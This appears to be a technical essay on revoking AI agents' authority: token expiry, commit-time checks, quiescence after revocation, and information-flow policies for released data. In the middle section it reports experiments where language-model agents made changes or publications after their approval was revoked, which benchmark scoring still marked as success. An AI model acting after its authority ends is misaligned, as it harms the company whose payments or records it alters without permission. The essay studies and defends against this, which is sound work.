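If a company revokes an agent's authority just after issuing a 300-second token, an agent that makes one call a second can still make up to 300 calls before the token expires. If the revocation is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, the average number of calls after the revocation is 150. A clerk who makes one payment a minute could make only five in the same 300 seconds, so a token lifetime that is safe for people may be far too long for agents.

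Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares credential revocation with cache coherence in computer hardware. Each processor keeps its own copies of data from shared memory, and when one processor changes a value, the other copies are out of date until the hardware cancels or refreshes them. A token is likewise a copy of a permission as it was at the time of issue. Hardware designers have several ways to limit how long old copies stay in use, and Parakhin simulated four of them for credentials. In one scenario, an agent makes 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and the authority revokes its credential at the start.

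| Method | Settings | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the credential to expire | Expires after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Check the credential periodically | Every 23 ticks, plus one tick for the check | 100 × 24 = 2,400 |
| Send a notice at once | The notice takes 5 ticks to arrive | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Limit the number of calls | The agent must renew after 50 calls | 50 |

These figures come from a simulated scenario with no randomness, so all ten runs gave the same results. They confirm the multiplication but don't show how real systems behave. The differences also depend on the settings. For example, a credential that expired after half a tick would also have allowed 50 calls.

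Limiting the number of calls a credential allows also limits how many an agent can make after revocation, however fast it works. If the credential allows *n* calls and the agent has made *k* of them when the company revokes the credential, the agent can make at most *n* − *k* more before the authority refuses to renew it.

For a slow agent, a call limit can be worse than an expiry time. An agent that makes one payment a minute needs 50 minutes to use up a 50-call credential, but can make only five payments with a 300-second token. In Parakhin's banking scenario, ten agents each acted in about half of the ticks. Call limits allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations, compared with 29.9 for expiry times and 14.9 for immediate notices. A credential that ends after 50 calls or 300 seconds, whichever comes first, would limit both fast and slow agents.

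The limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent and a sub-agent with 50 calls each can make 100 between them. It also doesn't restrict which calls the agent makes. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could use its remaining calls for the most damaging actions available. For the invoices, even one wrong payment may be unacceptable.

### The "new enemy" problem

A short delay can still cause trouble if a service learns of changes in the wrong order. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe the central system that stores access lists for Google services such as Calendar, Drive and YouTube. They call this the "new enemy" problem and give two examples:

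- Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list, then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they take on the folder's list. If a server applies the second change without the first, Bob can open the new documents.
- Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, then asks Charlie to add text. If a server checks Bob's request against the old list, he can read text that Charlie wrote after Bob lost access.

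In both cases Bob sees something that did not exist, or was not in the folder, while he had permission. That is worse than letting him open the old text for a few more seconds, since he could have read it earlier. Similarly, if the company revokes Mara's authority and then adds €50,000 to the account for her successor, a payment service that has recorded the deposit but not the revocation would let Mara's agents spend the new money.

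Zanzibar gives every change a timestamp, and if one change could have influenced another, the earlier one always has the smaller timestamp. When Charlie saves his text, the application requests a "zookie", a token that contains the current timestamp, from Zanzibar and stores it with the text. When someone later tries to read that text, Zanzibar checks their access against a list at least as recent as the zookie. If Alice removes Bob at time 10 and Charlie adds his text at time 20, the check uses a list from time 20 or later, which reflects Bob's removal.

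This puts changes in the right order, but it doesn't make a revocation immediate. Bob may still open the old version for a short time, because Zanzibar runs most checks against a nearby copy of the lists that may be slightly out of date. When someone wants to change a document, Zanzibar checks the request against the latest list instead.

Making a payment is more like changing data than reading it, so it needs the stricter check. But Pang and colleagues note that the application does not have to run the check in the same transaction as the change. A revocation can therefore arrive after the check and before the change.

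### Short-lived credentials or central checks

A company can shorten the delay before a revocation takes effect by issuing tokens that expire sooner, or it can avoid tokens by having every service check each request with a central system. The choice affects speed, reliability and privacy.

Central checks can be fast. Zanzibar handles millions of requests a second and answers 95% of them within 10 milliseconds, a small delay for an agent that waits seconds for a language model. However, it gets this speed by reading nearby copies of the permission list, which may be out of date. Pang and colleagues rejected always using the latest list because data centres around the world would have to coordinate on every check, making checks slower and more likely to fail. Tokens need no outside check on each call, but a revocation doesn't take effect until they expire.

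If the central system fails, services have to refuse requests they can't check. Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. Few companies can run a system that reliable. With tokens, agents can keep working through an outage until their tokens expire. This advantage shrinks as token lifetimes get shorter, since an agent with a ten-second token stops within ten seconds of the issuer going down.

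The operator of a central system also sees who asked to do what, and when. A company may want this record for its own agents, but it is more sensitive when the requests go to services run by others. Web browsers had a similar problem when checking certificates, the signed files that prove a website's identity. A browser could ask a certificate's issuer whether it was still valid, which let the issuer see which sites people visited. Let's Encrypt, one of the largest issuers, ended this service in August 2025, mainly for that reason. Short-lived tokens reveal less because their issuer sees only the renewals.

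In the invoice task, short-lived tokens are reasonable for reading invoices, but central checks are better for payments, where a single payment made after revocation can cost thousands of euros. Even with a central check, permission can be revoked in the gap, however short, between the check and the payment.

### One complete justification at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro removes that gap with a rule called commit-time authorisation. The service that carries out an action must check the authority for it in the same indivisible step, and must find at least one justification that is complete and current. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

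| Evidence | What it could be for the ninth invoice | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The purchasing manager's approval is in force and names this exact payment | She withdraws it |
| Premise | The invoice is still the version she approved | The supplier sends a corrected version |
| Dependency | The warehouse has confirmed delivery | The confirmation has not arrived |
| Binding | The payee, account and amount match the approved ones | The agent changes the account number |
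| Eligibility | The sub-agent's part of the task is still active | The company cancels that part |

Every action needs a grant and a binding. The company's policy determines which of the other three are necessary.

All the evidence has to belong to the same justification, as the corrected invoice example showed. In Santos-Grueiro's original version, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. Approval 4 covers version 8, the current one, but has since been revoked.

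| | In force? | Covers the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |

Signatures don't stop a service from combining the two, because both pieces of evidence are genuine. The faulty rule and the correct one differ only in their order:

- Faulty: for every kind of evidence, some justification supplies it.
- Correct: some justification supplies every kind of evidence.

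Every piece of evidence carries the identifier of its justification, and the service enforces the correct rule by refusing evidence whose identifiers differ. When Santos-Grueiro removed this check from one version of the software, that version accepted the mixed evidence. He constructed the case himself and found no example among the product flaws he examined, so it isn't clear how often real systems make this mistake.

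If the company revokes one grant but another complete justification covers the same payment, the rule still allows the payment.

### When approvals and payments are in separate systems

If one database holds both the approvals and the payments, the service can lock the records, check them and pay before anyone can change them. With two separate services, the approval could change while the payment service is acting on it.

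Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact payment. The approval service issues it after checking the justification, and the payment service uses it up in the same step as it pays.

He compared this reservation with simpler methods in 300 runs involving a change to a support ticket. The approval service revoked the approval either before the last check or just after it, while the ticket itself stayed the same. Checking only the ticket's version let the change through in both cases. Rereading the approval before the change caught the earlier revocation but missed the later one, and only the reservation stopped the change in both cases.

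If the company revokes the approval after the approval service has issued a one-second reservation, the payment can still go through until that second is over, or slightly longer if the two services' clocks disagree. The 300 runs did not test this gap, because every revocation came before the service issued a reservation. Closing it completely would require either reservations that the approval service can cancel or a single transaction across both services.

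### What the Lean proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro checked the reasoning with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. In the model, anyone may revoke a grant, change a record or cancel part of a task between two actions. The main theorem is that every action in the log had a complete, valid justification when it took effect.

The proof is by induction on the events. The log starts empty. A revocation or another outside change adds nothing to the log and doesn't alter what earlier entries record about the time they were made. An action can enter the log only through a single indivisible step that examines the current evidence, finds a valid justification and carries out the action. The check and the effect therefore always use the same permissions, which the short fixed-authority proof had to assume.

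The theorem needs every action to pass through such a step. A stronger version also guarantees that an approval in force was given for the record's current version, and it has three further premises:

- the policy requires evidence about the version;
- the services that issue evidence are honest, so that each justification names the version that was current when somebody gave the approval;
- no two justifications share an identifier.

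Twenty of the 139 theorems in the Lean files are counterexamples that show the limits of a check or a premise. For instance, if a service reuses an identifier, mixed evidence can pass. If the policy leaves out a relevant fact, the service can take a forbidden action even though it checks everything in one step.

Lean verified the model, not the Python programs used in the experiments. The model also keeps the policy fixed. Grants can be added or revoked, but the list of evidence that a payment needs stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a case where the company starts requiring a second signature halfway through the task.

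### What agents do when their authority ends

An agent that knew about every revocation might stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five language models on 18 tasks that involved changing records. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. When the agent had prepared or first tried to make the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. With nothing enforcing the rule, this many runs ended with the task complete but the change unauthorised:

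| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused to answer in the other runs.

The column without a signal makes the agents look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs none of their tools could reveal the permission change. In the other 14, rereading the record would have revealed it, but GPT still made eight unauthorised changes and Sonnet nine. The status tool helped only when agents used it, which GPT did after the permission change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12.

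Notices worked very well for three of the models when they arrived in time. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen had sent the final change together with the preparation, so the notice came too late.

A second experiment gave agents a whole software job on OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. They had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to a production site. Their instructions named a separately approved test site to use if they lost permission for production. In some runs, the owner revoked the production approval after the agent had read it. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did four such runs with a publishing service that checked only whether the files had changed, and all twelve publications went through despite the revocation. When the service also checked the approval at the commit point, it allowed none of the twelve. In eleven of those runs the agent then published to the test site,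 and in one it stopped. The smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, seldom got as far as publishing, so their results provide little evidence about revocation.

The code in all twelve unauthorised publications passed its tests, so success at the task can hide a lack of authority. Santos-Grueiro found the same with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. Its scoring program compares only the final database with the expected one, so it gave full marks to all 13 runs in which an agent completed the task after losing permission.

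LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then run the approved action without consulting the language model again, so the agent can't react if the facts behind the approval change during the pause. This happened in 23 runs, and LangChain carried out all 28 pending changes. The added check refused all 28 in the matching protected runs.

An agent can also invalidate its own approval. Somebody had approved two changes to version 7 of a ticket, and all five models sent them together. The first change produced version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second. LangChain made both changes, while the protected version refused the second.

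### What the check costs

Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and less than 1 millisecond on average to the complete process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. These increases are relative to a simpler program that enforced the same rules and also used reservations, so they measure the time added by CommitGate's general-purpose evidence format. A company that has no such check today would notice the delay from reservations more, since issuing and using them accounted for most of the total time.

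If a company shortens its reservations to make revocation faster, legitimate payments may fail. When one client program sent sixteen requests at once, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, because the program took a median of 342 milliseconds between receiving a reservation and using it. With a separate process for each request, more than 95% finished in time.

Conflicting requests also fail. When sixteen requests tried to change the same record, one succeeded and created a new version, so the other fifteen failed. If every payment depended on the version of the whole account, paying one invoice would block the others. Tying each approval only to the facts it depends on avoids this. In nine harmless cases, checks against a counter for the whole service blocked all nine, while checks against narrower evidence allowed them all.

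### Why stopping the agent does not stop the payment

Commit-time checks work for a service that performs them. The sub-agent's queued payment may be at a service that checked the authority when the payment arrived and won't check again. The company could try three obvious remedies, and all of them might fail:

- **Cancelling the task.** The Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol through which agents give one another tasks, both treat cancellation as a request. A reply confirms that the other side received it or tried to act on it. The payment may already be further along.
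- **Ending the sub-agent's process.** This stops the program on one computer, but the payment is now in the payment service's queue and no longer needs the sub-agent.
- **Revoking the token.** The service used the token to accept the payment and may not look at it again before paying. The sub-agent may also have used it to obtain other credentials or set a timer.

Doing all three still isn't enough, because none of them affects the queue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, therefore ask when a company can safely conclude that a withdrawn grant will cause no further actions. They call this state root-scoped quiescence, where the "root" is the original grant, here the company's grant to Mara. The company can reach this state while other work continues.

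### Root-scoped quiescence step by step

Each grant has a version number. Suppose Mara's is at version 4 when the company withdraws it.

1. The company makes a cut, a permanent record that version 4 has ended. In the same step, it fixes the list of services that could act on version 4 and the list of messages already on their way between them. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate authority under version 4.
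2. The system finds all the work that relies on version 4, including tasks, credentials, timers and queued payments. Work that also has an independent grant may continue, but it must first switch to that grant in a single recorded step, for the same operation and with no wider effect.
3. Each service sets a barrier in its own log. After the barrier, it refuses every action that relies on version 4. For each action it had already accepted and not yet closed, it issues a receipt that gives the action's position in the log and the barrier's position.
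4. The system accounts for every message on the list from step 1. Each one must have exactly one outcome: a service accepted it, a barrier stopped it, or it passed an expiry time that the service enforces.
5. Each service signs a report, and a program combines the reports into a verdict.

The cut and the barriers happen at different times because the payment service can't act on a revocation until it is notified. If the company makes the cut at 10:00:00 and the payment service sets its barrier at 10:00:02, the service may still accept the sub-agent's payment at 10:00:01 but would refuse it at 10:00:03. A payment can therefore go through after the revocation, but the method guarantees that the company has a record of any that does, and that no more can follow once the barrier is set.

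Without step 4, the program could get the wrong answer from true reports. Suppose the sub-agent also left a payment with a scheduling service, which sent it to the payment service just before the cut. The scheduling service reports that it has nothing left, and the payment service reports that nothing has arrived. Both reports are true because the payment is still in transit. The list fixed at the cut includes the message carrying the payment, so the program can tell that its outcome is missing. Each message has its own identifier, so counting one payment twice can't hide the loss of another.

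There are three possible verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** all the evidence is complete, and no registered service can take another action under version 4.
- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows that something is still open, such as a queued payment.
- **Indeterminate:** nothing is known to be open, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

If one service reports an open payment and another doesn't answer, the verdict is "not quiescent", because one open payment is enough to establish that. A missing answer never counts as "quiescent", however long the company waits, so if a service stays offline forever, the company may never get a "quiescent" verdict.

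Zhu and Wang prove that a "quiescent" verdict is never wrong if their assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is that the list of services is complete, since the verdict doesn't cover an unregistered route, such as the company's online bank. The services must also keep accurate logs and enforce their barriers.

### Seventeen tests without a live provider

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 cases. Seven used a worker program that had already scheduled an action. In the first three groups below, the worker confirmed a cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway.

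| What happened before the late action | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and a cut, but no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, a cut and a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| A cut and a barrier, then a restart or an attempt by a process that had loaded the old records | 2 | Refused in both |

The action was already scheduled before the cut in the first three groups, so the barrier explains the difference.

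In the other ten cases, the program correctly:

- accounted for two actions accepted before the barrier (one case);
- moved work to an independent grant (one case);
- returned "indeterminate" when a barrier or a provider's evidence was missing (two cases);
- returned "not quiescent" when work or a message was still open (two cases);
- refused to issue a conflicting certificate, accept half of a joint authorisation, count an invented message or reopen a finished one (four cases).

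All 17 results matched those the researchers had specified. A separately written checking program gave the same results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered and given new hashes to match.

The tests ran entirely locally, with no live provider, and an "action" was only an entry in a file. They show that the implementation follows its design, including after a restart. They can't show whether a real payment service could supply the receipts and barriers, or how long a company would wait for a verdict.

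### When a provider offers no way to check or block

Suppose the payment service can't report whether it still holds the payment and can't block it either. It may have discarded the payment, or it may pay tomorrow. The company sees the same replies in both cases, so it could be wrong whether it concludes that the payment has stopped or that it is still pending. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can always give a definite and correct answer from such evidence. The right verdict is "indeterminate", however much computing or cryptography the company uses.

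The company also needs the provider to supply a reliable status query, a barrier, an expiry time that the provider enforces, or a final receipt. This is easier to arrange before the work starts. The company could hold each payment in its own queue until it is due, which keeps the commit point under its control for as long as possible. If it has already sent a payment, it may still be able to stop it further along. For example, if the money has to come from the company's bank account, the bank could refuse the payment even though the payment service can't.

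## What happens to information already released

A company may be able to stop a queued payment after revoking an agent's authority, but it can't undo what the agent has already read. Suppose the agent opens a contract to check a supplier's discount, and the company then withdraws the agent's permission to read contracts. The monitor refuses any further attempt to open the file, but the text is still in the agent's context, which the language model receives as input. The agent may also have saved the discount to its memory or sent it to the sub-agent. Closing the file, as the later Bell–LaPadula theorem requires, doesn't affect any of these copies.

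An information flow policy covers where information may go after someone has read it. Such a policy is needed to determine what should happen to copies of released information, because rules about opening files can't determine that.

### Noninterference

The standard security property for information flow is noninterference, which requires that what an observer sees does not depend on information the observer is not allowed to learn. Testing a program for noninterference involves comparing two runs that differ only in the secret information and checking that the observer sees the same outputs in both.

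Suppose the discount is either 1% or 2%, and the sub-agent is not allowed to learn which. If the agent tells it to "pay invoice 7" in both cases, the message satisfies noninterference. If the agent instead works out the amount due on a €1,000 invoice and writes "pay €990" or "pay €980", the message violates noninterference, and the sub-agent can calculate the discount without opening the contract.

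This definition assumes that the information the observer is not allowed to learn stays the same throughout the run. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (Ching and Zhang, 2026) explains where the usual proof relies on this assumption. The proof divides the program's variables into public and secret ones, then shows by induction that two runs that agree on the public variables still agree after every step. If a secret variable becomes public partway through, it may hold different values in the two runs. The runs then disagree on a public variable, so the induction fails even though the program has not violated the policy.

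### Declassification, erasure and revocation

Ching and Zhang illustrate three ways a policy can change:

- **Declassification** makes secret information less restricted. In an auction, the bids stay secret until bidding closes, and then the program may publish the highest one.
- **Erasure** makes information more restricted, in the extreme case unavailable to everyone. A shop may use a customer's card number to complete a purchase, but afterwards it may not use the number or anything derived from it.
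- **Revocation** takes away someone's access. Alice may read a library book and take notes until she returns it. She then can't read the book, but she can still use her notes.

Erasure and revocation both restrict access, but they treat earlier releases differently. Ching and Zhang call a policy persistent if it lets a program release the same information again after the restriction, and transient if it doesn't. Alice's notes have a persistent policy, and the card number has a transient one. An instruction to "revoke the sub-agent's access to the discount" could describe either kind of policy.

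### Four points of disagreement

In *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015) compared nine earlier definitions of security under changing policies. They identified four kinds of information flow that a definition can accept or reject, which they call facets. For each one they gave an example where accepting the flow seems right and another where rejecting it does:

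| Facet | Reasonable to accept | Reasonable to reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Replay:** a program releases the same information again after revocation | The US military receives a file from the National Security Agency, deletes its copy and receives the file again | A program writes a card number to a log, clears the log and writes the number again |
| **Time-transitive flow:** information reaches someone in two permitted steps, though the direct route was never open | User input passes through two safety filters on its way to a database | A hospital keeps a former patient's data, and a doctor who joined after the patient left reads it |
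| **Direct release:** information counts as released once permission exists, even if nobody sent it | An application could read the data in memory the whole time | A program could have shown a salary on screen but didn't do so before the permission ended |
| **Whitelisting:** one part of the policy permits the flow and another forbids it | Publishing a key reveals a secret that was already public in encrypted form | A report gives Bob and Carla's average salary, and adding Bob's salary reveals Carla's after she has withdrawn permission |

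Four of the nine definitions accept replay, four reject it, and whether the remaining one accepts it depends on how much the observer remembers. All nine accept whitelisting flows.

Time-transitive flows matter when agents delegate. If the agent starts a sub-agent at eleven o'clock and passes on its notes, the sub-agent may learn the discount from those notes, even though neither agent can open the contract any more.

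Broberg and colleagues advise designers to decide how to treat each facet first and then write a definition to match, since they don't recommend one answer for every system. The programming language Rx shows why the order matters. Its designers meant to prevent time-transitive flows, but Broberg and colleagues found that the language's formal definition allows them.

### One program with two verdicts

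Suppose the discount is 2%, and the following happens:

1. At nine, the sub-agent has permission to learn the discount, and the agent sends it "2%".
2. At ten, the company withdraws that permission.
3. At eleven, the agent sends "2%" again.

Under a definition of security called Gradual Release, an observer's knowledge may grow only when the program makes a permitted release. Before nine, the sub-agent considers both 1% and 2% possible. After the first message it knows the value is 2%, and the second message doesn't add to that knowledge, so the program is secure by this definition.

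A definition by Hicks and colleagues instead requires noninterference between policy changes, so the period after ten has to satisfy the new policy by itself. In that period, the agent would send "1%" if the discount were 1% and "2%" if it were 2%. The message depends on information that the sub-agent may no longer learn, so the program is insecure under this definition.

Gradual Release tests whether the observer learns anything new, while the other definition tests whether the message depends on information that is now forbidden. Broberg and colleagues had to adapt both to a common model to compare them, partly because Gradual Release has no changing policy, only individual steps marked as releases. The opposite verdicts therefore reflect each definition's main idea more than its original details.

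Gradual Release also assumes that the observer forgets nothing. Askarov and Chong dropped this assumption. An observer who remembers only the second message learns the discount at eleven, when the policy forbids it, so the program is insecure against that observer. A sub-agent that lost its context at half past ten would be in a similar position. However, requiring security against every possible pattern of forgetting may be too strict, because some patterns are unrealistic.

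### Permitted flows and prohibited flows

Definitions can also disagree when a message reveals that the policy has changed. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2018) gives an example with a policy authority, a sender and a receiver. In the invoice example, these could be the company, the agent and a supplier. The company decides privately whether the agent may write to the supplier, and the policy never lets information pass from the company to the supplier, even indirectly. If the company gives permission and the agent writes, the supplier can work out that the company agreed, because otherwise no message would have arrived.

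This is secure on a permissive reading, which gives priority to permitted flows, because the policy allowed the agent's message. It is insecure on a prohibitive reading, which gives priority to forbidden flows, because the supplier has learned about the company's decision.

Any system that is secure on the prohibitive reading is also secure on the permissive one. Eggert and van der Meyden prove that the two readings agree on every system exactly when the policy is local, leaving aside permissions for principals that never act. A policy is local if any two principals, by pooling what they may know, can always tell whether information may flow from one to the other. The policy in the example is not local because the agent and the supplier, even together, can't tell whether the company has given its permission.

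The company could make the policy local by keeping sole control of it and telling everyone its current state. It would also be enough for each sender to always know whom it may send information to. But a company may have good reason to keep a change private, for example while it investigates Mara, and then it has to choose a reading of the policy.

Under the permissive reading, but not the prohibitive one, adding a permission can make a secure system insecure. Suppose the company permits a message to reach the receiver only if two earlier events happened in a particular order. The receiver is then allowed to learn that order from the message's arrival. If the company later permits the message after either order, the receiver is no longer allowed to learn from its arrival which event came first, but the system may still reveal it.

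Eggert and van der Meyden also show that access control can enforce a dynamic information flow policy. They describe a system in which the sets of objects that each principal may read and alter can change with every action. Their conditions include these:

- What a principal observes depends only on the objects it may read.
- An action can change only objects that the principal carrying it out may alter.
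- A principal can make an object readable to someone else only if it can read that object itself.
- If one principal may alter an object that another may read, the policy must currently permit information to flow from the first to the second.

The list of objects a principal may read is itself an object the principal can read. A change to the principal's permissions is therefore also information, and it is subject to the same conditions as other information.

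On both readings, a permitted action adds to what a principal may know and a forbidden one leaves it unchanged, so no action reduces it. A system can therefore meet either definition even if the agent remembers the discount and later passes it to a principal it is then allowed to communicate with.

### Dynamic release

Li and Zhang proposed dynamic release in 2022 as a single definition that covers declassification, erasure and revocation. Ching and Zhang added the first method of enforcing it with a proof. In their programming language, each variable has a label that can specify who may learn its value before and after an event, and whether the policy is transient or persistent.

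The definition considers separately what each output reveals, because an observer's total knowledge never shrinks. Once the shop has seen the card number, it can never again regard every card number as possible, so a definition based on total knowledge can't express erasure.

For the agent's second message, let *K* be the set of discounts that could have produced it. Since the message is "2%", *K* = {2%}. The definition requires:

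- under a transient policy, that *K* contain every possible discount, {1%, 2%};
- under a persistent policy, that *K* contain every discount consistent with the earlier messages, {2%}.

The second message therefore violates a transient policy but satisfies a persistent one. The verdict on the program now depends on a label the designer chose.

A type checker examines the program before it runs. If a release is safe only under some condition, the programmer writes that condition into the command. The program tests it on reaching the command and skips the command if it is false. The checker accepts a repeated release under a persistent policy only if the value can't change and the command tests for a record that the value was already released to the same level. If the value could change, the agent could "repeat" a discount that had since fallen to 1%, which would release new information.

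Ching and Zhang prove that every program that passes the checker satisfies its dynamic release policy on every run. They repair the usual induction by choosing one kind of protected information and following the group of variables that it is not allowed to flow into. They judge whether a flow is allowed by considering all possible later events, so variables can leave this group but never join it. Two runs that agree on the group therefore continue to agree.

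The theorem doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. It also treats information as released only when the program outputs it, so the card number may still be in the computer's memory after an erasure. The proof guarantees only that later outputs won't reveal the number.

Another rule is that a program may not let secret information determine whether it changes the policy, because the change could reveal a secret such as the company's private decision.

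Ching and Zhang built a prototype in Rust and used it for parts of a conference reviewing system and a voting system, about 1,700 lines in all. The reviewing system reproduces a known flaw in which an administrator could preview a password reminder and see another user's password. With the new labels, the program can release a password only after checking that the person requesting it owns it. The protection increased the median running time from 0.029 to 0.033 milliseconds for the reviewing system and from 5.694 to 5.736 milliseconds for the voting system. Programmers must write all the labels and conditions by hand, which was manageable at this size but could be difficult in a large program.

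Neither system contains a language model. The method could plausibly check the ordinary code that loads files into an agent's context, saves its memory and sends its messages. But a model's answer may depend on anything in its context, so the method would have to treat everything the agent writes after reading the contract as potentially revealing the discount.

### What a designer has to choose

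A company that revokes access to information can forbid further use of it, require its deletion or accept that past release is final. For the discount, these choices mean:

| Choice | What the agents may do after revocation | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid further use | Keep their copies, but not send or act on the discount | A check on every later action that could depend on it |
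| Require deletion | Keep no copy | A way to find and delete every copy, including saved memories, messages and amounts calculated from the discount |
| Accept past release as final | Keep the discount and repeat it to principals that already received it | A record of what each principal received |

Deleting the information protects best against later theft of the stored data, but it fails if even one copy is missed. Forbidding further use is easier because the system can control outputs without finding every copy, but it may block harmless work, such as a payment whose amount already includes the discount. Accepting that the information has been released interferes least with the task, and it may be the only realistic choice once an outside supplier has the information.

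The right choice can differ for each piece of information. The sub-agent could keep the invoice amounts it already has, while the company forbids further use of the contract. For the customer's calendar entries, the GDPR's rules on withdrawn consent limit the choice. The company should make the choice when it grants access, because it can't reliably find or restrict copies later if nobody tracked them from the start.

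## Proving and testing a guarantee for changing permissions

A proof about permissions can cover an agent's future actions, such as paying an invoice or sending a message, because a monitor can refuse them. It can't make the agent forget a discount it has already read. The fixed-authority proof compared every action with one unchanging set of permissions. If permissions can change, the guarantee must also specify when an action needs permission. The commit point is the best choice because it is the last moment when the system can refuse the action.

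### The replacement theorem

Suppose an agent asks to carry out an action *a* when the authority state is σ. A justification for *a* consists of everything that the company's policy requires for that action:

- a chain of live grants from the company to the agent, all of which cover *a*;
- any necessary approval, still in force and given for exactly *a*;
- any other necessary facts, such as the invoice's current version or enough money left in the budget.

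Write J(σ, *a*) if at least one complete justification for *a* exists in σ. Whenever a protected action takes effect, the system adds the pair (*a*, σ) to a log, where σ is the authority state at the commit point. The theorem states that after any sequence of grants, delegations, approvals, revocations and actions:

1. J(σ, *a*) is true for every pair (*a*, σ) in the log;
2. every grant and approval on record came from a principal that had the power to give it at the time.

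The second part excludes monitors like McLean's System Z, which could satisfy the first part by granting whatever an agent requests.

The proof is by induction on the number of events. At the start the log is empty, and the only grants on record come from the company. Suppose both parts hold after *n* events. There are five possibilities for the next event:

- Grant: the monitor confirms that the grant comes from the company and records it. The log doesn't change.
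- Delegation: the monitor confirms that the giver may delegate and currently holds the authority it is passing on, then records the grant. The log doesn't change.
- Approval: the monitor confirms that the approver has the power to permit this action, then records the approval together with the exact action. The log doesn't change.
- Revocation: the monitor ends the grant and whatever depends on it under the company's rule. If that rule makes the company the new source of some grants, the company has the power to give them. Each log entry keeps the state in which its action took effect, so earlier payments remain justified.
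- Action: in one indivisible step, the monitor looks for a justification in the current state and either refuses the action or lets it take effect and adds (*a*, σ) to the log. Any new entry therefore satisfies J(σ, *a*).

Both parts therefore hold after *n* + 1 events. A queued payment doesn't need a separate case because it enters the log only when it takes effect, and the last case then applies.

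The theorem doesn't show that the company's rules are wise. With the rules share_work and cover_absence, the sub-agent could gain the right to pay through permitted steps, and its payments would count as justified under the theorem. The company has to check separately that its own rules can't leak a right, even though no procedure can decide this for every set of rules.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem about commit-time authorisation, which he checked in Lean, is close to the first part, but it takes the record of grants as given and so doesn't establish the second. The safety property in *DelegateGuard* concerns the chain itself. Whenever data moves, an active chain of ever narrower permissions must connect the agent to a user's grant. The proof is short. Data moves only after the monitor has authorised the action, and the monitor authorises it only if the chain is active. But a user could revoke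 a permission after the authorisation and before the data moves, so the proof also needs the premise that the check and the effect form a single step.

### Twelve orders of four events

Suppose Mara and the purchasing manager have independently authorised the agent to pay an invoice, and either grant is enough. Four events follow: the monitor checks the request, the payment service commits the payment, and Mara and the manager each revoke their grant. If the check comes before the commit, there are 4!/2 = 12 possible orders. Each row of the table covers two of these orders, because either grant can end first. Wrong decisions are in bold.

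| Order of events | Correct decision | Checks once | Stops after any revocation | Checks both grants at commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, commit, revocation, revocation | Pay | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Check, revocation, commit, revocation | Pay | Pays | **Refuses** | Pays |
| Revocation, check, commit, revocation | Pay | Pays | **Refuses** | Pays |
| Check, revocation, revocation, commit | Refuse | **Pays** | Refuses | Refuses |
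| Revocation, check, revocation, commit | Refuse | **Pays** | Refuses | Refuses |
| Revocation, revocation, check, commit | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

In six of the twelve orders, the payment has no authority at the commit point, and a monitor that checks once permits four of these. A monitor that stops after any revocation never permits an unauthorised payment, but it refuses four valid ones. A monitor that checks at commit time decides all twelve correctly.

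A narrow set of tests could miss either fault. If the tests revoke only one of the two grants, the payment still has authority, so checking once always gives the right answer. If the payment has only one grant to begin with, stopping after any revocation is always correct.

Santos-Grueiro describes a subtler fault, in which the service rechecks only the grant that the monitor chose earlier when it reaches the commit point. If the monitor always chooses Mara's grant when both are live, the service makes an error in only one of the twelve orders: the check, Mara's revocation, the commit and the manager's revocation. It refuses the payment at the commit although the manager's grant is still live.

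With *n* independent grants there are (*n* + 2)!/2 orders, which is 60 for three grants and about 240 million for ten. Enumeration is therefore useful for finding faults in small cases, while the induction covers any number of grants.

### Who has to make the premises true

The theorem has five premises, and the author of a proof can't guarantee any of them alone:

| Premise | Who must secure it | Test that would expose a failure |
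|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | The engineers who control the agent's credentials and network access | Try to make a payment by every route that avoids the monitor |
| Authentic grants and consent | The operators of the identity system and the designers of the approval screen | Let an attacker control the agent, then have it try to approve its own request or widen a delegation |
| An accurate account of each action's effects | The developers of each tool | Run the action on a copy of the system and compare every change with the recorded request |
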